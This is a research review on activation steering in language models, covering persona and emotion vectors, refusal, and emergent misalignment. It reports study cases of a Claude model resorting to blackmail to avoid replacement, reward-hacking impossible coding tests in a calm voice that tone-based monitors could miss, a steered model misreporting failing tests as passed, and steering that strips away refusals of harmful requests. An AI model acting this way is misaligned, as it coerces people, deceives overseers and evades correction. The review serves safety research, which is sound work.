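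In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) built a vector for a compliant persona. In Llama 3.1 8B, this vector was only weakly opposed to the refusal direction (cosine −0.18), but adding it at layer 20 cut refusals of harmful requests from 97% to 2%. Adding the refusal direction at layer 14 didn't bring refusals back, while adding it at layers 22 and 24 raised them to 66%. This suggests that the persona vector stops the model from acting on a tendency to refuse that earlier layers have already computed.

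In their strongest result, Zhong and Li restored refusals to 97% by ablating the persona direction at layer 20. This is less informative than it seems because they had just added the direction at that layer, so the ablation mostly undid their own intervention. Ablating the direction at layer 22 is a better test. This restored refusals to 86%, while ablating a random direction there had no effect.

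The persona is also related to caution, since the questions used to build its vector included requests for information without warnings. The vector's cosine with the refusal direction, −0.18, is about 12 times the size of a random direction's, so a strong push could still have a substantial effect through the overlap. Steering reduced refusals, but only 42% of the steered answers were classed as real compliance, and 56% were incoherent or otherwise degenerate.

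Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, looked for a better direction to remove by training one instead of using the known refusal direction. They aimed for a corrected vector that would preserve refusals of harmful requests, keep its intended effect, and not cause extra refusals of harmless requests. The training procedure treats the last two aims as limits and gives either one more weight whenever the vector exceeds its limit.

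They tested vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction by humans), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows average harmful compliance across the three behaviours and seven test conditions, three of which involved attacks absent from training.

| Condition | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
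| Refusal direction removed from vector | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed from vector | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors kept about 105% of the intended effect in Qwen 7B, 88% in Qwen 14B and 113% in Llama. False refusals stayed within about 3 points of the unsteered level, even on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a vector can be separated from the useful part. Their results show that a model can become more power-seeking, for example, without complying with more harmful requests, so the trait need not produce the original cross-effect. The results show less clearly that they isolated a harmful part. Removing one should return compliance to its original level, but in both Qwen models compliance fell below that level, probably because the training rewards new refusals as well as restored ones. When Li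 and Kasneci dropped both limits in a test on Llama, false refusals rose by 50 points and the intended effect reversed. The learned direction therefore depends on what the experimenter designs the training to protect.

### Preventative steering

Steering can also affect refusal when an experimenter uses it during fine-tuning and then switches it off. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on data that would also teach it to invent facts. Normally, training changes the weights so that the model's activations move along the hallucination direction. In preventative steering, the developer adds the hallucination vector to the activations throughout training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the model then has less need to learn this shift, because the vector already supplies it. After training, the developer removes the vector, and the model should show less of the trait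 than it would after ordinary fine-tuning.

Adding a trait's vector during training, known as preventative steering, can reduce the trait in the finished model. The alternative is to subtract the vector whenever the model answers. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, examined the side effects of preventative steering when the training data is benign. They recommend it because it preserves general knowledge, but they did not test refusal.

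In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that displayed either hallucination or sycophancy, adding the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. A strength of 0 is ordinary fine-tuning, which left every model with a trait score between 89% and 100%. The table shows harmful compliance on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

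| Trait | Model | Compliance at strength 0 | Compliance at strength 3 | Trait score at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Hallucination | Qwen 2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Hallucination | Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen 2.5 7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen 2.5 14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |
| Sycophancy | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |

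Steering Qwen 7B against hallucination almost eliminated its compliance with these harmful requests, but the model still invented facts most of the time. Its MMLU score stayed between 69.6% and 70.3%, and its coherence did not fall. The drop in compliance was by far the largest change, and a developer who checked only hallucination, coherence and general knowledge would have missed it.

Tang and colleagues suggest that the vector may act more strongly on refusal than on hallucination. They also give another explanation, which seems more likely. The hallucination data probably damaged refusal, and steering may have prevented that damage without making the model any safer than it was originally. After ordinary fine-tuning, harmful compliance in Qwen 7B was 72% with the hallucination data but only 20% with the sycophancy data. They don't report the original models' compliance on the same requests,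 which is needed to tell how much of the change was prevention.

Such data could plausibly damage refusal, because a model that learns to answer every question confidently, including those it cannot answer, also learns never to decline. If declining out of ignorance and declining out of caution rely on some of the same mechanisms, both could weaken together. Tang and colleagues did not test this.

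The contrast between refusal and the trait may also be smaller than it looks. In all three models, most of the fall in harmful compliance came at strengths up to 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96%. A score that close to the maximum could change little even if the tendency to invent facts weakened considerably.

The results also differed between safety benchmarks. As hallucination steering increased, the Qwen models' scores fell towards zero on HarmBench and StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests. But on unsafe requests from XSTest, a benchmark that also tests for exaggerated caution, compliance levelled off at 25–30% in Qwen 7B and 37–43% in Qwen 14B. Sycophancy steering moved the benchmark scores in different directions in every model. In Qwen 14B, compliance stayed at 48% on HarmBench, the StrongREJECT score fell from 67% to 61%, and compliance on XSTest rose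 from 42% to 59%.

Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be noise. Chance is unlikely to explain falls of 39 to 85 points in all three models, but random directions can change refusal too, and Tang and colleagues had no random-vector control to show whether the hallucination vector in particular was responsible. They also used only the unsafe requests from XSTest, so they can't tell whether the steered models had recovered good judgement or had started to refuse harmless requests as well.

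### Refusal is only part of caution

Caution also includes warnings and hedges, which most steering studies don't measure. The judge used by Li and colleagues, for instance, ignores disclaimers and assesses whether the rest of the answer is harmful. If steering removed every warning from a model's answers but didn't affect its refusals, their measure of harmful compliance would barely change.

Other researchers treat hedging and refusal as separate behaviours. *Jagged Judges* (2026) scores each one separately and tells its judge to ignore warnings and caveats when scoring refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified the language that 16 models used when they refused, and found that they declined with certainty and never hedged. A model's refusal rate may therefore be a poor indicator of how often it hedges when it answers.

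Models also seem to hedge too little in general. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), which reviews earlier work on how models express uncertainty, reports that they tend to favour decisive answers. In one study it covers, models reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. A model that is cautious about harmful requests can therefore still be overconfident about facts.

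Some evidence suggests that training can change how often a model hedges as a side effect. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined LLaVA-1.5 7B, a model that answers questions about images, before and after training on another language model's preferences between answers. On three hallucination benchmarks, the model used "possibly" 1.2 times as often after training, "appears to be" 2.1 times as often and "seems to be" 4.1 times as often. The paper attributes this to the stylistic preferences of the model that judged the answers. More hedging might be an improvement if the model is unsure what an image shows, but phrase counts don't show whether the hedges were justified. The experiment also didn't push a single trait, so it doesn't show that hedging is coupled to hallucination.

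Over-warning is even harder to assess because these steering studies don't report how often models answered harmless requests with unnecessary warnings. The nearest evidence is on false refusals, a different behavior, which rose or fell with overlap in the tests by Li and colleagues.

Measurements of hedging can also depend heavily on how a request is worded. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a study of how models respond to biology questions with possible safety risks, first found that a model hedged on every prompt in the study's most hazardous group, but those prompts only described a category of topic. When the researchers used explicit requests instead, the model stopped hedging, refusing 67% and complying with 33%. An experiment testing whether a trait affects caution as a whole would therefore need to use explicit requests, both harmful and harmless, and count refusals, warnings and hedges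 separately.

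## What happened when emotions were turned up inside Claude?

Most of the steering experiments described so far used small open models, but Anthropic can also access the internals of its own commercial models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) turned emotions up and down inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the fullest test of this kind on a commercial model. They measured how each emotion changed the model's stated preferences and how often the model resorted to blackmail, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users.

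Emotions in this study are less stable than traits. The vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, so while Claude writes a story they track the character's emotions, and afterwards they may return to tracking the Assistant's. The researchers found no lasting mood in the model's activity, and they stress that their results don't show that Claude feels anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise says the evidence concerns emotion concepts, "not complete artificial emotions".

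The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* reports that critics accused Anthropic of treating a program like a person. Anthropic replies that it uses "desperate" only as a name for a measurable pattern of activity that changes what the model does.

### Building 171 emotion vectors

The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, such as happy, calm and desperate. For each word, Claude wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, for a total of 205,200. The researchers read ten stories for each of 30 emotions to check that the intended emotion was present.

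They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual stream over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for an emotion is

v = average over stories about that emotion − average over all the emotions

Unlike a persona vector, an emotion vector compares one emotion with all the others, so it leaves out whatever emotional stories have in common.

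Features unrelated to emotion sometimes affected the readings along these vectors. To reduce this, the researchers ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model and found the principal components, the directions along which the activations varied most. They took enough of these to account for half of the variation and removed them from each vector:

cleaned v = v − Σ (v·p)p

The sum runs over the chosen directions p, each of length 1. Directional ablation uses the same arithmetic, but changes the model's activations instead of the vector. This cleaning can't remove a confound that appears only in emotional stories. The main findings also held with the uncleaned vectors.

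The vectors respond to the meaning of a text as well as to emotional words. In a message from a user who reported taking Tylenol for back pain, raising only the dose towards a lethal level made the "afraid" vector more active and the "calm" vector less active.

Sofroniew and colleagues give steering strength as a fraction of the average length of the activations at the same layer:

h′ = h + α × (average length of h) × (v / length of v)

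At a strength of 0.5, the added vector is half as long as a typical activation. If the two are at right angles, adding the vector turns the activation by about 27 degrees. This scale makes strengths easier to compare between layers and models than multiples of a difference of means would. But it doesn't show how far an emotion moves the activations in ordinary use, so a strength of 0.5 doesn't mean that an emotion is at half intensity.

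### What the model says it would prefer

The first steering experiment used 64 activities, ranging from appealing to repugnant. The researchers showed Claude every pair of activities in both orders and asked it to choose one each time, which gave 4,032 comparisons. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players from their game results. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

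They next asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured how active each emotion vector was. Activities that produced more activity in the "blissful" vector tended to have higher Elo scores (a correlation of 0.71), while those that produced more in the "hostile" vector tended to have lower ones (−0.74).

To test whether the vectors could also change preferences, the researchers steered half of the activities and left the other half alone. They tried 35 vectors, each at a strength of 0.5, and added them only at the tokens describing an activity. "Blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, an activity that had been chosen half the time over another would be chosen 77% of the time after gaining 212 points, or 15% of the time after losing 303.

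Across the 35 vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with the link between emotion and preference in the unsteered model. This is good evidence that the vectors capture something the model uses when it chooses. It is weaker evidence about the model's values, because steering the words for an activity may just have made the activity look more pleasant. The experiment also measured stated choices, which may not match what a model does.

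### Desperation, calm and blackmail

In the blackmail test, Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. According to Anthropic's own summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), an early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios. The released version rarely does.

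Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate of blackmail, and adding "calm" lowered it. Subtracting "calm" produced some extreme answers, such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL."

Reducing agitation doesn't always make the model safer. Adding calm reduced blackmail, but subtracting "nervous" increased it. Anthropic suggests this may be because the model lost its hesitation.

A moderate increase in anger led to more blackmail, but a large one reduced it because the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. An experimenter who counted only blackmail would record the drop as an improvement.

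In the coding test, Claude had to meet requirements that no honest solution could satisfy. One task was to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Claude's first solution was correct but too slow. Claude then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and used a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. This is reward hacking, where a model passes a test without doing the intended task. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure, peaked when Claude considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating on a set of similar tasks, and steering towards "calm" reduced it.

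### Cheating in a composed voice

Subtracting "calm" and adding "desperate" increased cheating by about the same amount. With less calm, the model wrote outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and celebrated when the tests passed, but with more desperation, its reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical while it cheated.

A reviewer who looks for signs of agitation would notice the first kind of cheating but could miss the second. An LLM judge that rated only how desperate the answers sounded might report that the steering had failed, even though the model was cheating more often. These tests therefore need to score the model's behavior separately from its tone.

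The vector may affect the model's choice of action more than its choice of words, so the calm prose is not evidence that the model was deliberately hiding anything. But Anthropic warns that training a model to suppress emotional expression could teach it to mask these states, and proposes monitoring the vectors directly.

### Is it desperation, or a task going badly?

People would call a model's situation desperate if it kept failing, so the vector might partly represent failure itself. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in three open models in *Breaking Bad*. They built a "task badness" direction from stories about everyday tasks going well or badly. The stories contained no emotional words and no cheating.

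In Qwen3.6-27B, the task badness direction promoted words such as "attempt" and "unable", while the desperation direction promoted words for panic and despair. On a coding task with contradictory tests, the unsteered model cheated 97% of the time. Subtracting the task badness direction at a strength of 0.25 lowered this to 39%, a larger reduction than subtracting the desperation direction produced. Emotion still seems to matter, since the mood-related part of the task badness direction had an even stronger effect by itself.

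A push of 0.5 ended the cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed. It may have stopped cheating because it no longer recognised that it was failing.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also compared these pushes with the changes that occur without steering. In the ten turns before Qwen cheated, its activation along the direction rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation's total length. That rise is about a tenth of a push at 0.25 and less than a fifth of the smallest push they tried. So steering can show that strengthening a state increases cheating without showing that the ordinary rise is large enough to cause it. The same limit may apply to the preference experiment in Claude, which used a strength of 0.5.

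The link to cheating also varied between models. In gpt-oss-20b, task badness was high before the model cheated, but it was just as high in runs where the model failed without cheating, so using it as a warning sign would have raised many false alarms.

### Less flattery, more harshness

Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering Claude towards positive emotions such as happiness, love and calm made it more sycophantic, while suppressing them reduced sycophancy but made it harsher. This fits the results of warmth training. It also means that steering towards calm, which reduces blackmail and cheating, increases sycophancy.

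The harshness may generalize less across models than the sycophancy. Steering Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B towards a blend of happy, loving and proud also made them more sycophantic. Steering them away from this blend made Qwen somewhat harsher but had no such effect on Gemma.

Researchers also tested whether approval-seeking might explain why positive emotions lead to flattery in these two models. A direction for approval-seeking increased sycophancy, but once they removed the part it shared with positive emotions, the remainder reduced sycophancy while the answers stayed warm. The trade-off may therefore be avoidable, at least in some models.

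*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) steered models along two broader dimensions, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). Arousal had the more consistent effects. The table shows its effects on Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of harmful requests and agreement with a user's political opinions.

| Arousal strength | Refusal | Agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|
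| −0.30 | 93.5% | 61% |
| 0 | 86.5% | 78% |
| +0.30 | 59.5% | 84% |

Random directions had little effect on either behaviour, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the changes. But some of the steered answers to harmful requests may have been unusable. Fewer than 2% broke down at strengths up to 0.20, and between 29% and 71% did at 0.45.

These results conflict with those from Claude, where calm increased sycophancy. One possible reason is that the "calm" vector combines low arousal with pleasantness, and the pleasantness had more influence in Claude. The sycophancy tests may also differ too much to compare.

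### How far the results hold in open models

Researchers have mostly replicated the arrangement of the vectors in other models. In Claude, the emotion vectors differ most along a direction that matches human ratings of valence, and second most along one that matches ratings of arousal. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure in the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has had no post-training. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, used two smaller models. The table gives the correlations with human ratings.

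| Model | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B (base) | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Apertus 8B | 0.76 | 0.45 |

The figures for the last two models are the highest from any layer when Gemma wrote the stories. When Apertus wrote them, the arousal correlations were only 0.21 and 0.17. Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated either, because it appeared as a separate dimension only in later layers and with the full set of 171 emotions.

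The agreement on valence suggests that the arrangement comes from pretraining and is not specific to Claude. But it is weak evidence about behaviour. Hollowell found a valence correlation of 0.48 in the numbers Gemma assigns to words before its first layer does any computation, so part of the pattern comes from word meaning alone.

Hong (2026), in *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, repeated the preference experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and replicated it only in part. Without steering, positive emotions correlated with preferred activities about as strongly as in Claude. Steering at the same relative strength with the "content" vector lowered an activity's Elo score by 4.6 points, while the "hostile" vector raised it by 0.7. Only 3 of the 35 vectors moved preferences in the expected direction.

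Hong attributes the reversal to safety training, because positive emotions made Llama reject unsafe activities more strongly, which pulled the average down. He attributes the small size of the effects partly to Llama's narrower range of Elo scores. But that range is only 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, and the effects are at least 46 times smaller. Another likely reason is that Hong steered at one layer, while Sofroniew and colleagues steered across several.

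*Gemotions*, an independent replication, ran the blackmail test on Gemma 4 31B, with 100 trials per condition. The model chose blackmail in 82% of trials with calm added, 86% without steering, 89% with desperation added and 91% with calm subtracted. The order matches Claude's, but even the nine-point gap between the highest and lowest rates could plausibly be chance. The 86% rate without steering also left little room for an increase.

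Making a model sound emotional is easier. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), a separate emotion classifier rated steering as successful in 37 of 40 scenarios. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) varied the extraction settings and the models' numerical precision, and found that these technical choices can affect how closely such studies agree.

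Removing emotion directions has had smaller effects than adding them. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) removed emotion directions from two small Qwen 2.5 models that were classifying tweets as positive or negative. Accuracy fell by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than when they removed random directions and changed the activations by a similar amount. On film reviews, the extra loss was under one point and not statistically significant.

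## Why do traits move together?

There are four main explanations for why pushing one trait moves others. They make different predictions, so experiments can partly tell them apart.

| Explanation | Idea | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping directions | The vectors for two traits point partly the same way | Removing the overlap removes the cross-effect |
| Superposition | A model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so unrelated concepts share space | Some couplings make no psychological sense, and they differ from model to model |
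| Whole-character inference | One trait is evidence about who is speaking, and that person has other traits | Coupled traits go together in people and stories, and base models already have the couplings |
| Joint training | Post-training rewarded two habits together | Base models lack the coupling, and a different training recipe changes it |

Overlap describes how pushing one trait affects another. The other three explanations are about why the traits became linked, so overlap can be true alongside any of them.

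### Removing the overlap

In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tested the overlap explanation on the Big Five personality traits. They built a vector for each trait in Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B, then asked the models interview-style personality questions while steering them towards or away from that trait. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits. Each result is the score when steering towards a trait minus the score when steering away from it, so it must be between -4 and 4.

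In Llama, steering openness moved openness by 3.1 points and neuroticism by −3.5, a larger change than the intended one. Bhandari and colleagues then made the five vectors perpendicular, with every cosine below 0.00000001. Steering openness still moved openness by 2.9 points and neuroticism by −3.0. The table gives all the Llama results with perpendicular vectors.

| Trait pushed | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Openness |
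|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 3.67 | 2.78 | 2.44 | −3.11 | 2.89 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.56 | 2.89 | −1.11 | −2.00 | 1.44 |
| Extraversion | 1.25 | −0.38 | 3.00 | −2.50 | 1.88 |
| Neuroticism | −3.13 | −2.50 | −1.63 | 3.25 | −1.38 |
| Openness | 2.70 | 1.90 | 3.00 | −3.00 | 2.90 |

Overlap between the vectors is not the whole explanation. If it were, the adjustment would have brought every number off the diagonal close to zero. Averaged over the five pushes, the largest cross-effect fell only from 3.1 to 2.9 points in Llama and from 2.6 to 2.2 in Ministral. Fluency under openness steering also fell with the adjustment, from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering up and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when steering down, although the 5.0 and 3.8 figures come from an earlier study by the same group.

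Perpendicular vectors can still produce linked behaviour for several reasons. One is that each new vector can still overlap with the other trait's original vector. Suppose the original vectors for openness and calm are 60 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.5). The method rotates each of them outwards by 15 degrees, which makes them perpendicular to each other but leaves the new openness vector 75 degrees from the original calm vector (a cosine of 0.26). If the original calm vector was the one that tracked calm behaviour, about half of the overlap remains.

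Later layers can also combine directions that were separate. Say that openness is the first entry of an activation and calm is the second, so the two are exactly perpendicular. A later layer adds the two entries together and uses the sum to set how cheerful the next sentence will be. Raising openness from 1 to 4 raises the sum by 3, and the sentence comes out sounding both more open and less neurotic. The text itself has a similar effect, because a model writes each word on the basis of the words before it. After an enthusiastic first sentence, an anxious second one is less likely whatever the vectors are. (A judge that rates any cheerful answer as less neurotic would add to the apparent link.)

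The scores are reported to two decimal places but are less precise than that. Each trait's scores move in steps of an eighth, a ninth or a tenth of a point, so each score probably averages only eight to ten answers. The experiment also had no random-vector control. But the pattern is too large and too regular to be noise, and most of the same traits moved together in Ministral.

Removing overlap helped more with refusal, where it shrank the change in harmful compliance by 15–25% in the larger models. This may be partly because Li and colleagues kept the refusal direction fixed and made each steering vector perpendicular to it. They had chosen that direction because it controlled refusal in tests, whereas Bhandari and colleagues rotated all five vectors at once without knowing which directions the model uses. Most of the cross-effect still remained in both cases.

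### More concepts than dimensions

A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. Language models seem to represent many more concepts than that. Researchers look for these concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used a list of about 131,000 features for Llama 3.1 8B, 32 times the 4,096 entries in each of its activations.

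Superposition is the idea that a model fits in many concepts by letting their directions overlap slightly. In two dimensions, three concepts could lie 120 degrees apart. Each pair then has a cosine of −0.5, so pushing the activation one unit towards any concept moves it half a unit away from each of the other two. This overlap does little harm if the concepts rarely appear together, but steering adds a concept to every token at unusual strength. Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a reason for the cross-effects in *SteeringSafety*, but they did not test this hypothesis.

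Crowding alone should link traits only weakly. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so a push along one would move the other by less than a fiftieth as much. The Big Five cross-effects, however, were nearly as large as the intended effects. Superposition can explain effects of that size only if particular concepts are unusually close together in the model, and something else would then have to explain why those concepts are close.

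Personality vectors have more in common with each other than random vectors do. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built vectors for eight styles of thinking from the answers of models playing fictional characters. They also built vectors for pairs of styles and tried to reconstruct each one from two single-style vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors for the pair's own two styles accounted for roughly 85% of the squared length of the pair's vector. Vectors for two unrelated styles still accounted for about 40%, while for a random vector the figure was practically zero.

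Zai and colleagues take this as a sign that the directions for different styles share a component, but the similarity may come from the data. Each vector compares the ten highest-scoring characters with the ten lowest, and some characters, such as Aladdin, scored high on most of the styles. If the same characters appear in several groups, that alone will make the vectors similar.

*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, 2026) tests the idea more directly, using training that makes models behave badly in general. If training strengthens one feature, it should also strengthen nearby features. In five models, features linked to such training data were closer to features for harmful behaviour than features linked to harmless data were. Removing the training examples nearest to the harmful features cut misaligned behaviour by 34.5%, which was better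 than removing examples at random or letting an LLM judge choose them.

This is good evidence that closeness matters, but weaker evidence for superposition, because features can be close for two reasons. The features for bad medical advice and cruelty may lie near each other because the model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, or because malicious people do both.

### One trait as evidence of a character

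According to the whole-character explanation, one trait is evidence of what kind of person is writing, and therefore of that person's other traits. Marks and colleagues use this idea to predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give the example's answer.

The reasoning follows Bayes' rule:

probability of a character, given the behaviour ∝ probability of the behaviour, given the character × prior probability of the character

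Suppose, using invented numbers, a model gives a 99% probability to the Assistant being a careful helper and 1% to its being a saboteur. A careful helper puts a security flaw into code one time in a thousand, and a saboteur does so half the time. After one flawed answer, the relative weights are 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for the saboteur and 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099 for the helper, so the probability of a saboteur rises to 83%. If the user had asked for flawed code to use in a security class, both characters would be about equally likely to supply it, and the probability of a saboteur would stay at about 1%. Under this explanation, fine-tuning has a similar result, although it doesn't literally carry out the calculation.

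If models organise traits by character, their activations should vary along a few broad dimensions of character. Lu and colleagues looked for these dimensions in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost, and answer 240 questions chosen to bring out differences. They averaged the activations for each role and found the directions along which these averages varied most.

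Between 4 and 19 dimensions were enough to explain 70% of the variation between roles. The main one ran from roles like evaluator, reviewer and consultant to roles like bard, ghost and leviathan, and the roles fell in almost the same order along it in all three models (correlations above 0.92). The default Assistant was close to one end of this dimension and somewhere in the middle of the other leading ones. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over all the fully played roles, which gives a direction very similar to the main dimension.

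Pushing a model along this axis changes many traits at once. Qwen, told only to act as an economist, answered as one born in São Paulo when it was pushed moderately away from the Assistant. Pushed to extremes, Llama and Gemma wrote the mystical prose described earlier. Traits also line up along the axis, with transparent, grounded and flexible near the Assistant end and enigmatic, subversive and dramatic near the other.

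The axis partly predates post-training. When Lu and colleagues ran Gemma's role-playing answers through its base model, the main dimensions came out nearly identical. They also steered two base models towards the Assistant end and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The completions mentioned therapists and consultants more often and religious callings less often. Post-training seems to have built on existing helpful human characters and added other associations, such as being an AI.

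### Holding a model to its character

If harmful behaviours come with a change of character, then keeping the character in place should prevent many of them together. Lu and colleagues tested this with activation capping, which sets a minimum level along the Assistant Axis:

h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, with length 1, and τ is the minimum projection. If the projection h·v is 2 and τ is 3, the formula adds one unit of v, which raises the projection to 3. If the projection is 4, nothing changes. Lu and colleagues capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, and set τ at roughly the default Assistant's typical level.

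They tried this on 1,100 prompts that use a persona to get harmful answers, covering 44 kinds of harm. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary puts the reduction at roughly 50%. The nearly 60% figure may be a little optimistic, because the researchers used the same kinds of tests to choose the layers and the minimum. In simulated conversations, capping also stopped Qwen from encouraging a user's delusions and Llama from endorsing a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

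One number per layer therefore affects a wide range of bad behaviour, as the whole-character explanation predicts. But distance from the Assistant doesn't determine which other traits appear. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from it, yet the demon gave harmful answers more often. Across all the roles, position on the axis correlated only moderately with harmful answers (0.39–0.52). The role dimensions also account for 19–34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats, so they don't capture most of what a model computes.

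### Narrow training, broad misalignment

Fine-tuning can change a character even more widely than steering does. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported the effect in February 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw without mentioning it. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. For example, it recommended a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions, while the rate for the newer GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning was about 50%.

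The most informative control used the same flawed code, but the user asked for it, for instance for teaching. Broad misalignment largely disappeared, as the saboteur example predicts. Since the code was the same, the model must have learned something from the context, such as whether the person writing the code meant harm.

Another control shows that broad misalignment is different from a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Models trained to comply with such requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned, whereas the models trained on insecure code became broadly misaligned but mostly continued to refuse explicit harmful requests.

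Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the new character inside GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on bad advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, it answered a user who asked how to make money quickly with suggestions such as robbing a bank. Using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, they found the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most and steered the model with each one. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. A "bad boy" persona also appeared in the chain of thought of some reasoning models that had been rewarded for bad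 answers.

Vetter and colleagues found similar features in four open models. As a control, they also tested random features from the same pool, the features that had changed most, and these almost never caused coherent misalignment. In Gemma 3 27B, one feature for a harmful persona produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. But only a fifth of the features they had selected for their meaning worked at all. The three strongest features in Gemma 2 9B produced different kinds of bad answer, from fantasies of world domination to rigid views on gender, so they don't seem to represent a single villainous character.

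### Was the character there before?

The whole-character explanation holds only if the character exists before the narrow training begins. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this in Qwen 2.5 14B. Nadaf gave the model the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, any difference in the activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated subject areas and kept the four most important directions in the activations for each. The sets of directions overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions.

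Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad data while removing these directions from its activations. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions instead made no difference. Adding the directions to a model not trained on the bad data made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which weakens the evidence that the shared character causes the spread. A model that hasn't learned to give bad advice has nothing to generalise, so the result doesn't show that the directions carry only the spread. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the most important control in the model's answers. After training, the models that had seen insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, and those that had seen it as teaching material did so 4.5–8.0% of the time, although the second group was expected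 to have the lower rate. The expected difference appeared only in the first step of training, and it was small.

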